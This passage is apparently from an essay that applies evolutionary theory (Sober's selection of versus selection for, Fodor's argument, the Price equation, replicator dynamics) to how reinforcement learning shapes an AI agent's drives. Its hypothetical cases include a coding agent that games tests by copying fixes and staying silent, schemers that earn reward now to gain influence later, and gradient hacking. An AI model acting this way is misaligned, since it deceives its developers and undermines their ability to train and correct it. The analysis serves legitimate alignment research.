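The candour drive loses reward whenever the agent has copied a fix and never gains any, so updates weaken it. Then $c$ falls below 3/8 and the training-gaming drive starts to grow. A forecaster who looked only at the training-gaming drive's average would expect that drive to stay the same strength, because the average for copying alone doesn't show that the rewards favour copying combined with silence.

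Defenders of the gene-centred view accept such interactions. Dawkins treats a gene's companions as part of its environment, like temperature or predators, and in 1988 Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher developed this idea into a general way of redescribing selection. An S beside an A is in one environment, where it does better than another A would (1.0 against 0.9). An S beside another S is in a different environment, where it does far worse than an A would (0.2 against 1.0). Both are real effects of the gene, and averaging them is no more suspect than averaging a deer's advantage over summer and winter. On this view, the forecaster tracked too few drives. They would have predicted what happened if they had also calculated the candour drive's average effect and recalculated both averages after each update.

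Lloyd answers that this only renames the interactor, because finding out how S fares beside A requires first finding out how AS people fare. This seems right, and it is a practical problem for forecasting drives, because a network with ten interacting drives has about a thousand combinations of active and inactive ones. But Lloyd's point doesn't show that a drive has no effects of its own. Sober and Lewontin's objection is best taken as a warning about averages, which are safe to use over a few updates but become unreliable as the mix of drives changes.

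Averages can also hide how a gene does while it is rare. The University of Washington key includes a third version of the gene, C, and people with two copies of it have the highest fitness, 1.30. But when C is rare in a population of As, it is nearly always paired with an A, and AC people do slightly worse than AA people (0.890 against 0.898), so C dies out. In Hedrick's figures from Burkina Faso, AC people do better than AA people, and C takes over completely in a little more than 2,500 years. Similarly, training may never produce a sophisticated way of gaming the tests, however much reward it would eventually earn, if the first steps towards it earn slightly less than honest work.

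### Genes that spread at the body's expense

In all these cases a gene spreads by helping the bodies that carry it, at least on average. Other genes can spread even while harming the animals that carry them. Meiosis, the process that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives a parent's two versions of a gene an equal chance of getting into each one. In meiotic drive (which has nothing to do with motivation), one version gets into more than half of them. Suppose a rare gene gets into 90 per cent of its carriers' eggs and sperm. If $w$ is the carriers' fitness relative to everyone else's, the gene multiplies by $2 \times 0.9 \times w$ in each generation. If carriers have 40 per cent fewer offspring, $w$ is 0.6 and the gene multiplies by 1.08, so it still spreads.

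Lloyd's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Lewontin and the geneticist L. C. Dunn, around 1960, found selection at three levels in mice carrying the t allele. The allele itself had an advantage, selection also acted on the mice's pairs of alleles, and small groups died out when all their males were sterile. Here the allele is an interactor as well as a replicator, because it competes directly with its rival inside the body.

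Meiotic drive suggests that we can test whether a part has interests apart from the whole by checking whether it can prosper in a way that makes the whole do worse. Some people have compared meiotic drive to gradient hacking, the possibility that part of a model manipulates training to protect itself. But gradient descent has no obvious counterpart to meiosis, where genes compete with one another and the animal's success doesn't affect which ones win. Each update moves every weight in the direction that should raise the whole network's score. In the example of shared weights, the intended-task drive gained even though its own effect on reward was negative, but only because it shared weights with a drive whose effect was positive.

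Reinforcement learning leaves one way for a drive to affect its own training, because the model produces the attempts it learns from. A drive could lead the model to avoid attempts that would strengthen a rival drive, even when those attempts would earn more reward. The drive would then keep its influence while lowering the model's score, much as some genes spread while harming the body that carries them. Researchers could test for this by removing the drive from one copy of the model and training a second copy, which still has the drive, on the first copy's attempts. The drive should weaken in the second copy if it had depended on this avoidance, but keep growing if it merely shared weights with something useful.

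An ordinary training-gaming drive has no separate interests of this kind. It gains influence by raising the reward, so it is more like a gene for longer legs than a cheating gene. It conflicts with what the developers intended, because the reward doesn't fully capture their intentions. Making every part of the network serve the reward perfectly would not resolve that conflict.

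## Selection of a motivation and selection for it

When the tests are perfect, both of the coding agent's drives lead it to an honest repair and earn the same reward. Even if the drives persist and training does select between them, it isn't obvious how reward could favour one over the other. Biologists have a similar difficulty with traits that always occur together, and they deal with it by distinguishing selection of a trait from selection for it.

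### The sorting toy

Elliott Sober explained the distinction in 1984 with a toy, which he describes again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010). The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. Several disks divide the inside, each with smaller holes than the one above. When you shake the toy, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones fall to the bottom.

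If reaching the bottom counts as success, there is selection of green balls, since they are the ones that get there. But they get there because they are small. A small red ball would also fall through, and a large green ball would not. So there is selection for being small but not for being green.

Sober (2008) gives the general definitions in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. Selection of a trait occurs if individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it. Selection for a trait occurs if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better than the alternatives in the population would.

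The difference matters most when a harmful trait spreads. Sober (2000), in *Philosophy of Biology*, imagines zebras that face both predators and a disease, so speed and resistance to the disease are both advantages. If every fast zebra is vulnerable to the disease, every slow zebra is resistant, and predators are the greater danger, vulnerable zebras become more common. "Fast" and "vulnerable" have the same average fitness because the same animals have both traits, but those animals survive because they are fast and despite being vulnerable.

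Geneticists say that a useless gene hitchhikes when it spreads because it lies next to a useful one. The term also applies more loosely to traits. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought it couldn't explain musical ability or a talent for scientific theory, since neither would have helped our ancestors survive. Darwin answered that these abilities had hitchhiked on practical ones.

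Habits can hitchhike in training too, because every word of an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose again that 4 of 16 attempts pass, with advantages of 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure, and that the agent sometimes adds a friendly comment to its code, which the tests ignore. If the comment appears in 3 successes and 3 failures, its advantages add up to 1.5, and the update makes friendly comments more likely. If it appears in 1 success and 3 failures, the same rate in both groups, its advantages add up to zero. A habit hitchhikes only while it appears in a larger share of successes than of failures.

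The toy is misleading in one way, because it works like a sieve, whereas training doesn't remove the less successful drives. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) proposes replacing it with a computer game in which blue balls multiply faster than red ones and no ball ever disappears. The distinction still applies, because a ball's colour, not its size, determines how fast it multiplies.

### Fodor's argument and Sober's reply

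In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Fodor argues that natural selection cannot support claims about selection for a trait. One of his examples is a frog that snaps at flies in a place where nearly all the small black dots are flies. A frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots therefore catch the same number of flies and leave the same number of offspring. Their success would differ only where many of the dots were something else, such as pellets. Similarly, the game-playing agent learned to run right when its developers wanted it to collect the coin.

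The argument has five premises:

1. To explain why a trait is common, the theory of natural selection must be able to say that there was selection for it.
2. If two traits always occur together, a claim that there was selection for only one of them depends on what would have happened if they had come apart.
3. Only the intentions of an agent who does the selecting, or a law about which trait is fitter, could settle what would have happened.
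4. Natural selection has no such agent.
5. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too much on circumstances.

Fodor concludes that the theory can't explain why creatures have the traits they have. He illustrates the role of intentions with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. She selects for market value because she has money in mind, even if the best-selling zinnias also have the most elaborate roots. To support the fifth premise, he points out that there are many big creatures and many small ones, so neither size can be better in general.

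Sober agrees that natural selection has no mind, and Sober also accepts the premise about traits coming apart. He rejects the other three.

Sober disputes the first premise, replying that average fitnesses can explain a good deal without any claim about selection for a trait. Suppose altruists lose $c$ units of fitness to give their partners $b$ units. Let $r$ be the probability that an individual is an altruist if its partner is one, minus that probability if its partner is selfish. Altruism will then probably spread if and only if $r > c/b$. This is the condition for selection of altruists.

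The third premise leaves out an option that Fodor himself relies on. He grants that the toy doesn't sort by colour, and he attributes this to how the toy works, not to a law or anybody's intentions. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature couldn't determine which trait is selected for in the same way.

Sober argues that the fifth premise fails because Fodor looks for laws that don't mention the environment. There are plenty of laws that do, though biologists call them models, such as Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, and a generation has 100 males and 200 females. If they have 600 offspring, each male has 6 on average and each female has 3, since every offspring has one father and one mother. Parents who produce sons will therefore have more grandchildren. The model holds for any species that meets its conditions,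 even for populations that have never existed.

Fodor's conclusion would also make much of ordinary biology pointless, because biologists routinely separate correlated traits by experiment. Sober compares this to finding out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes you tipsy by trying each without the other. When two genes always occur together, researchers can disable one, then the other, then both.

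Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) developed the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*, and answered Sober and other critics in an update for the paperback. They insist that there is a fact about which trait causes success and that scientists can discover it by experiment, but they deny that natural selection can respond to this fact. They argue that natural selection responds only to the correlation between a trait and success, which is the same for both traits. They add that Sober's definition makes the theory empty, because if "there was selection for speed" just means that speed caused success, it can't explain the success.

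The charge of emptiness seems wrong, because biologists are usually explaining something that comes later. Zebras are fast now because speed helped their ancestors survive, and this isn't true by definition. The point about correlation is correct, but it is a weaker objection than Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini suppose. Fast zebras and vulnerable zebras increase at the same rate, since they are the same zebras. Sober can accept this and still say that only speed caused the increase.

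### Two drives that earn the same reward

Fodor's argument is more troublesome for motivations than for hearts or zebras. He notes that mental states cannot be distinguished by their consequences for reinforcement, because states with different contents can cause the same behaviour. He had behaviourist psychologists in mind, but the point applies almost unchanged to reinforcement learning.

Sober's reply helps less with the coding agent. In his examples, only one of the two correlated traits causes success. The agent's two drives can both cause an honest repair, so asking which one causes the reward doesn't separate them.

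Suppose the agent makes 16 attempts to fix a bug, graded by perfect tests. The intended-task drive and the training-gaming drive each lead 6 attempts, of which 4 pass. In the other 4 attempts, a third drive, to finish as quickly as possible, leads the agent to submit the code unchanged, and all 4 fail. Half of the 16 attempts pass, so each pass has an advantage of 0.5 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5. The advantages add up to 1 for each of the first two drives and −2 for the drive to finish quickly.

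The reward selects for honest repairs. It favours the two drives that produce them over the drive to finish quickly, but it favours neither of the two over the other. Whether training selects for a drive depends on which rival drive we compare it with, and the phrase "training selects for this drive" doesn't specify that rival.

Gradient descent has one advantage over natural selection, because calculating a slope for each weight is rather like running a small experiment on it. If a drive has no effect on the output, the weights that only it uses have slopes of zero and the update doesn't change them, whereas a useless gene can spread because it is on the same chromosome as a useful one. But when both drives make the honest repair more likely, the update strengthens both, so the calculation doesn't reveal which motive the developers wanted.

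On Fodor's view, a breeder's intentions settle what she is selecting for, and the same would be true of developers. But their intentions don't guarantee the result, because the update depends on the reward and not on what the developers intended. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves point out that breeders who wanted better wool or more milk also got animals with floppy ears and curly tails.

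The drive at work in a finished model is a property of its network. Researchers can investigate it, but they can't identify it from the record of rewards alone.

### What can break the tie

The most direct way to separate the drives is to include tasks on which they lead to different actions, such as bugs with a published fix that the agent can copy. If the two actions earn different rewards, the drives differ in fitness.

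It is harder to break the tie in favour of the intended-task drive. The training-gaming drive loses only when the agent misjudges what the grader will reward, for example by copying a fix without realising that the developers check for copying. A training-gaming drive tends to produce whatever behaviour the developers reward, so it partly causes the correlation between the two drives' actions. The zebra case is different, because a vulnerable zebra can't become resistant whenever the disease is present.

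The drives may also differ in how reliably they produce the same behaviour. Suppose an honest repair passes half the time. An agent with the intended-task drive always attempts one, so its average reward is 0.50. An agent with the training-gaming drive looks for a shortcut first, and in 4 per cent of attempts it wastes the whole attempt on one that doesn't work, which lowers its average reward to 0.48. The drives therefore differ in fitness. They no longer produce exactly the same behaviour, but a researcher might have to look at many attempts to notice. Reliability could also favour the training-gaming drive, if wanting the reward makes the agent check its work more carefully.

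It is less clear how to classify the disadvantage of longer reasoning. Mallen and Shlegeris treat the advantage of quick reasoning over a schemer's longer reasoning as a prior, but a reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objected that slowness can count against a motivation only if it lowers the reward, which would make it a selection pressure.

A drive that takes more reasoning is less fit when slowness lowers the reward, as it does if developers penalise long answers or the agent runs out of time. Otherwise, two drives that lead to the same repair earn the same reward however long they take. The faster drive could still have a real advantage from outside selection, because gradient descent might find a short chain of reasoning more easily than a long one.

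How easily a network learns each drive can matter at two stages. Before either drive exists, one may need fewer changes to the weights and so be more likely to form. This resembles mutation bias, in which one variant arises more often than another of equal fitness, and it isn't selection. Once both drives exist, one may improve faster with training, which makes it fitter as soon as it begins to get more reward. If both later perform equally well, the difference in fitness disappears, but the drive that was ahead may keep the influence it has gained.

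Two drives can also earn identical rewards and still grow at different rates. In the simplified model where drives cast votes, a drive that votes twice as strongly for the rewarded action gains twice as much strength from the same update. Fitness in biology is how fast a type multiplies, so a biologist might call the faster-growing drive fitter. But the reward didn't favour it, and a forecaster who compared only the rewards would predict equal growth.

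### Selecting for scheming

A schemer's drive combines a goal, such as making paperclips, with a strategy of earning reward now to gain influence later. Training can select for the strategy because, when the tests are faulty, it earns more reward than the drive to do the intended task.

Training does not select for the goal of making paperclips as long as that goal affects nothing the model does in training. A schemer that wanted to make staples would take the same actions and earn the same reward. The goal is like the green color of the small balls, which plays no part in their selection. If schemers that want paperclips become common, something else, such as pre-training, has to explain why they want paperclips.

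"Training selects for scheming" can mean that scheming causes a model to earn more reward than a particular alternative would. It can also mean, more loosely, that training tends to produce schemers. This second claim is about selection of schemers, and supporting it requires a further reason to expect schemers rather than other models that would score equally well.

Reward doesn't favour a schemer over a reward-seeker, or over a model that simply wants to do the job, on tasks where all three would do the same thing equally well. Someone who claims that training selects for scheming should therefore be able to name the rival motivation and describe a training task on which the schemer would earn more reward.

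## What gradient descent and natural selection share mathematically

Comparing the rewards two drives receive on a task shows which of them the reward favours, but not how much of the change in a trained model comes from one drive gaining on the other and how much comes from changes in the drives themselves. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates these two parts for any change in an average, and biologists use it to describe evolution. Researchers have also found simple evolutionary processes that, under certain assumptions, move a network's weights in the same direction as gradient descent. This doesn't by itself show that gradient descent is natural selection.

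### The Price equation

Suppose a collection has members numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Member $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the collection and has the value $\theta_i$ of some property, such as height. After a change, $q_i'$ is the share of the new collection that comes from member $i$, and $\theta_i'$ is the average value within that share. The overall average has then changed by

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \sum_i q_i'\theta_i' - \sum_i q_i\theta_i = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,\theta_i + \sum_i q_i'\,(\theta_i' - \theta_i).$$

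The last step only adds and subtracts $\sum_i q_i'\theta_i$. Now let $w_i = q_i'/q_i$ be the member's relative fitness, which is above 1 if its share has grown. The average of $w$ is always 1, because the new shares add up to 1. The first sum is therefore the covariance of fitness with the property, and the second is the average change in the property, weighted by fitness:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w, \theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta).$$

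The covariance term is the part of the change in the average due to selection. It is positive if members with high values tend to increase their share, and zero if all members are equally fit or all have the same value. The other term is the part due to members changing or their descendants differing from them. If a herd gets faster only through exercise, this term accounts for the whole increase in average speed.

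An example from Godfrey-Smith shows how the two terms can cancel. Of four animals, two are large, counted as 1, and two are small, counted as 0, so the average size is 0.5. One large animal has two offspring and the other has one, while one small animal has one and the other has none. The average is one offspring per animal, so these numbers are also the relative fitnesses. The covariance between size and relative fitness is 0.25, because the large animals have more offspring. The other term is −0.25, because one of the large animals' offspring is small. The two terms sum to zero, so the average size stays at 0.5.

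The Price equation follows from the definition of an average, so it can't be wrong, but it also can't be used to predict anything until someone supplies the fitnesses and the changes. It also doesn't identify causes. In Sober's zebra example, vulnerability to disease covaries positively with fitness just as speed does, so the covariance term measures selection of a trait, not selection for it.

The members don't have to be living things. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (Frank, 2017) allows any set whose members have shares or probabilities, and any way of tracing the new collection back to the old one. In one of Frank's examples, train travel becomes more common in a population. Suppose people start taking the train only after learning about it from a passenger. If we trace each new passenger back to an existing one, passengers have more descendants than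 other people, and the increase belongs to the covariance term. We could instead trace people back to their mothers. If mothers who take the train have as many children on average as other mothers, the covariance is zero, and the whole increase comes from children who travel differently from their mothers.

### Frank's law and single networks

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, starts from the Price equation and arrives at a formula that covers natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning methods. The first step is to draw the straight line that best fits fitness against the property. If its slope is $f$, the covariance term equals the variance of the property times $f$. When there are many properties, a table of variances and covariances, $M$, takes the place of the single variance, and $f$ becomes a list of slopes. Writing $b$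 for the other term of the Price equation and adding random noise $\xi$ gives

$$\Delta\theta = M f + b + \xi.$$

Frank calls $f$ the force, because it points towards better performance. $M$ is the metric, which determines how far a given force moves each property. For example, in a herd where every deer runs equally fast, the variance of speed is zero, so selection can't change speed, however useful a change would be. The bias $b$ covers changes that don't come from differences in fitness. In computing, Frank's main example of bias is momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next.

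A training run normally has one network, not a population. Frank connects the two cases by imagining the members of the population becoming more and more alike. The slope of the fitted line then approaches the gradient at a single point. The variances also shrink towards zero, so something else has to replace them in $M$. In plain gradient descent, the replacement is the learning rate, which is the same for every weight. Newton's method uses the inverse of the curvature, so it takes longer steps where the slope changes slowly. Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients and adds momentum.

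Frank argues that the substitution is legitimate because the change in a population's average depends on the population only through $M$, $f$ and $b$, so a single network with the same three quantities changes in the same way. He is right, and this explains why so many methods have similar equations. But in a herd, $M$ describes differences that exist among the deer, whereas in gradient descent it is a number that a developer picked. A single network has no variation, so its covariance term in the Price equation is zero and the entire update counts as change in the member. Frank's law puts the same update under $Mf$, the term that originally represented selection. The law therefore can't show that selection happens in a single network, and Frank describes it at this stage as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts".

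### Random mutations that follow the gradient

Some other results don't rely on relabelling. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that trial and error on one network can amount to gradient descent. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Add a small random number to every weight. These numbers have an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$.
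2. Calculate $\Delta U$, the change that this mutation makes to the network's error $U$.
3. Keep the mutation if the error doesn't rise. If it does rise, keep the mutation with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$ and otherwise restore the old weights.

The number $\beta$ sets how strict the procedure is. When the mutations are very small, each weight $x_i$ changes on average at the rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i},$$

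which is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. The procedure never calculates a gradient. It only rejects some of the mutations that go uphill, and it rejects more of them where the slope is steeper. Everything else averages out.

The match holds for the average of many runs, but a single run can look different. Suppose one weight has a slope of 0.1, a typical mutation changes it by 0.001, and $\beta$ is 1,000. The weight moves downhill by an average of 0.00005 per step, while chance moves it by about 0.001 in either direction. It takes about 400 steps for the total downhill movement to match the typical size of the accumulated random movement.

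If the procedure keeps only mutations that don't raise the error, the average movement still follows the gradient, but its size no longer depends on the gradient's steepness. In simulations, Whitelam and colleagues found that the match with gradient descent also holds approximately for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks. They point out that the match doesn't require a population. More elaborate evolutionary methods, such as those where networks exchange information or mutations add new connections, don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

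Models that look more like biology give similar results. In one model, a parent splits into two slightly different offspring, and the fitter one is more likely to found the next generation. In another, each new mutation in a large population either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. Both populations move along the fitness gradient on average if fitness is a fixed function of a continuous genome and mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. A rougher argument extends this to a population with many mutations at once, if its members mix their genes freely. None of these models allows new species to form or an individual's fitness to depend on what others do.

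The agreement is not very surprising, because when mutations are tiny and favour no direction, directions differ only in how fast fitness rises along them. Almost any rule that prefers fitter mutants must therefore move, on average, in the direction where fitness rises fastest. Two processes can share this property and still differ in most other respects.

Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope, while mutation and selection need not. The two also differ in their randomness. Gradient descent is random mainly because each batch contains only some of the possible tasks and attempts. Suppose two weights matter for the same tasks, and the slope for each is zero on average. One batch may push both up and the next may push both down, whereas random mutations would move them in opposite directions as often as in the same direction. In the coding agent, a lucky batch strengthens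 together all the drives that were active in the lucky attempts, and a mathematical model that assumes independent mutations would leave out this correlation.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start from a model that population geneticists use. Each individual has one copy of its genome, selection is strong, and mutations are rare enough for each to succeed or fail on its own. The corresponding algorithm tries random changes to a network's weights, tests each change separately and keeps the best. Kucharavy and colleagues prove that its steps approach those of gradient descent as the number of changes tried goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero. This holds where the error varies smoothly and the gradient is not zero.

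The population is assumed to be infinite because good directions are hard to find by chance. With three weights, a quarter of all random directions lie within 60 degrees of the gradient. With 100 weights, the fraction is about one in 20 million, according to a formula from Kucharavy and colleagues. They say an infinite population is neither realistic nor necessary in practice, since a less accurate direction can still improve the network. But calculating the gradient gives the best direction at once, even for a network with billions of weights. An evolutionary process and gradient descent may therefore agree in the limit of an infinite population and still differ enormously in how much they can learn in a given time.

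### Which optimizers can simulate evolution

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Whitelam and colleagues' rule for keeping mutations comes from the physics of heat and is of little use to biologists. Grimmer credits Kucharavy and colleagues with a more faithful account of evolution, but their method treats all directions alike and so cannot reproduce optimizers that take longer steps in some directions than in others. Grimmer finds that Frank's law classifies the parts of an optimizer in evolutionary terms but doesn't establish whether any evolutionary process would produce that optimizer.

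Grimmer's own model is an asexual population in which each individual's genotype is a long list of numbers. Individuals multiply in proportion to their fitness, and each offspring's genotype differs from its parent's by a small random mutation. The Price equation then gives the change in the average genotype $\bar\phi$ from one generation $g$ to the next:

$$\bar\phi_{g+1} - \bar\phi_g = V_g f_g.$$

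Here $V_g$ is the population's variance and $f_g$ is the slope of relative fitness. Mutations don't appear in the equation because their effects average to zero. If the individuals are fairly similar, $f_g$ is close to the gradient of the logarithm of fitness, and $V_g$ acts as the learning rate, so a population with more variation climbs the gradient faster. Grimmer notes that biologists have long described evolution this way, and that an equation Russell Lande published in the 1970s is a formula for gradient ascent.

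It would take too much computing to follow a whole population of networks, so Grimmer follows a small part of it. Choosing which part to follow brings in chance, which corresponds to genetic drift. Grimmer proves that the variance $W_g$ of this noise must be, to a good approximation,

$$W_g = \mu^2 I - (V_{g+1} - V_g),$$

where $\mu^2$ is the variance of the mutations and $I$ means that they are equally large in every direction. Suppose that $\mu^2$ is 0.0001 for a single weight. If the variance of the part being followed stays constant, the noise also has a variance of 0.0001. If that part becomes narrower by 0.0001, the noise doubles to 0.0002, because a narrow part could have come from more places in the population.

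With this kind of noise added, gradient descent on random batches faithfully simulates evolution. Many versions of Newton's method also do, as do many versions of natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's outputs. Adam does not, and Grimmer attributes this to its momentum. In Grimmer's model, the next generation depends on the present one, its fitness and its mutations. Momentum makes each step also depend on gradients from earlier steps, which have no obvious place in the model. Grimmer makes a small change to the momentum term so that Adam also simulates evolution faithfully.

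These results concern what developers could simulate, and ordinary training runs don't include the required noise. Even with that noise, one training run represents a single lineage, and only a weighted collection of such runs reproduces the whole population.

Grimmer also describes a population in a maze, where fitness is constant along the corridors and drops to zero at the walls. The population spreads along the corridors by mutation until part of it reaches the exit. Reaching the exit was a matter of luck for the first lineage to get out but not for the whole population, because mutation spreads a very large population predictably. Grimmer concludes that drift helped the lineage but not the population, although both descriptions are of the same events.

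In all these results, an individual is a whole network. Whitelam and colleagues mutate every weight at once and keep or discard all the changes together. In Grimmer's model, offspring inherit the entire list of numbers, so a training-gaming drive can spread only together with everything else in its network. To picture why the drive might grow, we can reasonably think of an update as a choice among imaginary, slightly different coding agents, some with a stronger training-gaming drive than others. But these agents compete with one another, and the theorems don't imply that the drives within a single agent also compete.

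### How fast a rare drive grows

To apply the mathematics to drives, we must assume that a network contains them and that they compete. Suppose drive A leads a share $p$ of the coding agent's attempts and drive B leads the rest. Their average rewards are $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the drives don't change. A single adjustable number $z$ (a logit) sets the share through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

In evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation makes a type grow in proportion to its share and to how far its reward exceeds the average. Drive A exceeds the average by $(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$, so

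$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(r_A - r_B).$$

Plain policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning, changes $z$ in proportion to the slope of average reward. That slope is $p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$. A change in $z$ then changes $p$ by a further factor of $p(1-p)$, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = [p(1-p)]^2 (r_A - r_B).$$

Both equations predict that the same drive will win, but they differ in how long it takes. At $p = 0.01$, policy gradient is about 100 times slower. If drive A earns 0.1 more than drive B, A's share rises from 1 to 50 per cent in 46 units of time under the replicator equation and in about 1,080 under policy gradient. More than 500 of those 1,080 units pass before the share reaches 2 per cent. A rare training-gaming drive could therefore earn more reward throughout a training run and still be rare at the end.

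A losing drive declines just as slowly. Reducing drive B from 50 per cent of attempts to 1 per cent also takes about 1,080 units, because its share falls more slowly as it becomes rarer. A developer who closes a leak shouldn't expect the next batches to remove what is left of the drive that exploited it.

The exact factor depends on how the network represents the choice. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the two equations when each action has its own logit. With two actions, policy gradient is then twice as fast as in the illustration, but still about 50 times slower than the replicator equation when one action has a probability of 1 per cent. Adam might also reduce the difference, because it takes relatively large steps for weights whose gradients have been small.

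Hennes and colleagues care about the difference because rewards can change during training. In one of their examples, a player of matching pennies wins by choosing the same side of a coin as an opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails after that. Policy gradient learns to play heads and is slow to switch, because by then it hardly ever plays tails. Adding a third option that always loses makes it much slower. An algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation adapts quickly in both versions. If a drive towards honest repairs has become rare by the time a leak is closed, it would recover slowly under policy gradient, as the choice of tails does.

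Faster average growth comes with much noisier individual updates when the program learns from a sample of attempts, as it does in practice. An action that the model rarely takes rarely appears in the sample, and to correct for this the program can divide the action's effect by its probability. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out in policy gradient but remains in the method based on the replicator equation. There, an action with a probability of 1 per cent gets a push 100 times larger when it appears.

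Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, extend the mathematics to any number of fixed policies, or ways of behaving, inside one model. If policy $i$ has a share $w_i$ and an average reward $r_i$, and $\bar R$ is the average reward over all the policies, plain policy gradient changes the policy's logit at the rate $w_i(r_i - \bar R)$. They prove that the share of every policy with less than the highest reward eventually shrinks towards zero. They also trained small language models to behave like such mixtures, and reinforcement learning shifted these models towards the better-rewarded policy, much as expected from the equations.

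They also compare policies that tie for the highest reward. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two such policies never changes. Under plain policy gradient, the ratio keeps growing in favour of the one that was more common at the start, as long as some worse policy remains. Suppose the intended-task drive controls 50 per cent of attempts, the training-gaming drive 25 per cent, and a drive to finish quickly the other 25 per cent. The tests are perfect, so the first two drives earn 1 each time and the drive to finish quickly earns 0. When the drive to finish quickly has fallen to about 7 per cent under policy gradient, the intended-task drive controls about 70 per cent of attempts and the training-gaming drive about 23 per cent. Under the replicator equation, the figures would be about 62 and 31 per cent.

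So the proportions of the two drives can change during training even when the tests are perfect and the reward favours neither drive. This is good if the intended-task drive is ahead when reinforcement learning begins, and bad if the training-gaming drive is. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the drive that is behind eventually disappears.

### Dividing an improvement into two parts

The equations for $p$ assume that the drives stay the same. The Price equation doesn't need this assumption, so we can use it when drives become more common and change at the same time. As a second illustration, suppose researchers can tell which drive led each attempt, and they compare two checkpoints:

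| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts led by drive A | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Average reward of drive A | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Average reward of drive B | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average reward of the model | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The model's average reward rises by 0.11. The part due to selection is the change in the shares, at the earlier rewards:

$$0.05 \times 0.6 - 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.01.$$

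The part due to change within the drives is the change in the rewards, at the later shares:

$$0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.10.$$

Selection between the drives therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the improvement, although drive A earned more than drive B at both checkpoints and gained on it. Most of the improvement came from each drive getting better at earning reward.

This answer depends on choosing drives as the members. If the whole network is the member, there is only one, with a share of 1 before and after. Its relative fitness is therefore 1, the covariance is zero, and the full 0.11 is change within the member. We could instead count every possible output as a member. A given repair either passes the tests or fails them, however likely the model is to write it, so its reward stays the same from one checkpoint to the next. Only the probabilities change, so the full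 0.11 is selection.

| What counts as a member | Selection | Change within members |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 0 | 0.11 |
| A drive | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| A possible output | 0.11 | 0 |

If we count outputs, any improvement on a fixed set of tasks with fixed tests qualifies as selection. A language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to every possible output, so even a repair that it could never have found before training counts as a rare type that has become common. All reinforcement learning can always be called selection in this way, but we can't infer from this whether the model's drives competed or changed.

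Even with drives as the members, the division is partly a matter of convention. The Price equation uses the earlier rewards for the selection term and the later shares for the term that measures change within the drives. Using the later rewards and the earlier shares instead would give the same result in this example, because both drives improved by the same amount. If drive A had improved from 0.6 to 0.8 and drive B had stayed at 0.4, the usual method would give 0.01 for selection and 0.05 for change within the drives, while the reverse method would give 0.02 and 0.04. The discrepancy is small when the checkpoints are close together, so researchers with many checkpoints can avoid most of it by adding up the results for each interval.

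The property doesn't have to be reward, and a developer worried about cheating may do better to measure cheating directly. Suppose drive A, the training-gaming drive, copies a published fix in 90 per cent of the attempts it leads at both checkpoints. Drive B, the intended-task drive, never copies at the earlier checkpoint but copies in 20 per cent of its attempts at the later one, perhaps because the model has come to believe that the developers don't mind. If drive A's share of attempts rises from 20 to 25 per cent, as before, copying rises from 18 to 37.5 per cent of all attempts. The growth of the training-gaming drive accounts for 4.5 percentage points of this increase, and the change in the intended-task drive accounts for the other 15. A developer who saw copying double and concluded that the training-gaming drive had doubled would try to suppress the wrong drive.

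## Selection among motivations or construction of them

If the coding agent starts to copy published fixes more often, the training-gaming drive may have grown stronger relative to the intended-task drive, or the intended-task drive may itself have changed so that it now leads to copying. In the early 1980s Richard Lewontin called these two kinds of change variational and transformational. In variational change, some kinds of member in a collection become more common while each member stays the same. In transformational change, the members themselves change. His example of transformational change was the stars, which age because each one goes through the same stages. He counted Darwin's theory as variational and most earlier theories of evolution as transformational, including Lamarck's, in which animals change during their lives and pass the changes on.

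### Sober's classroom

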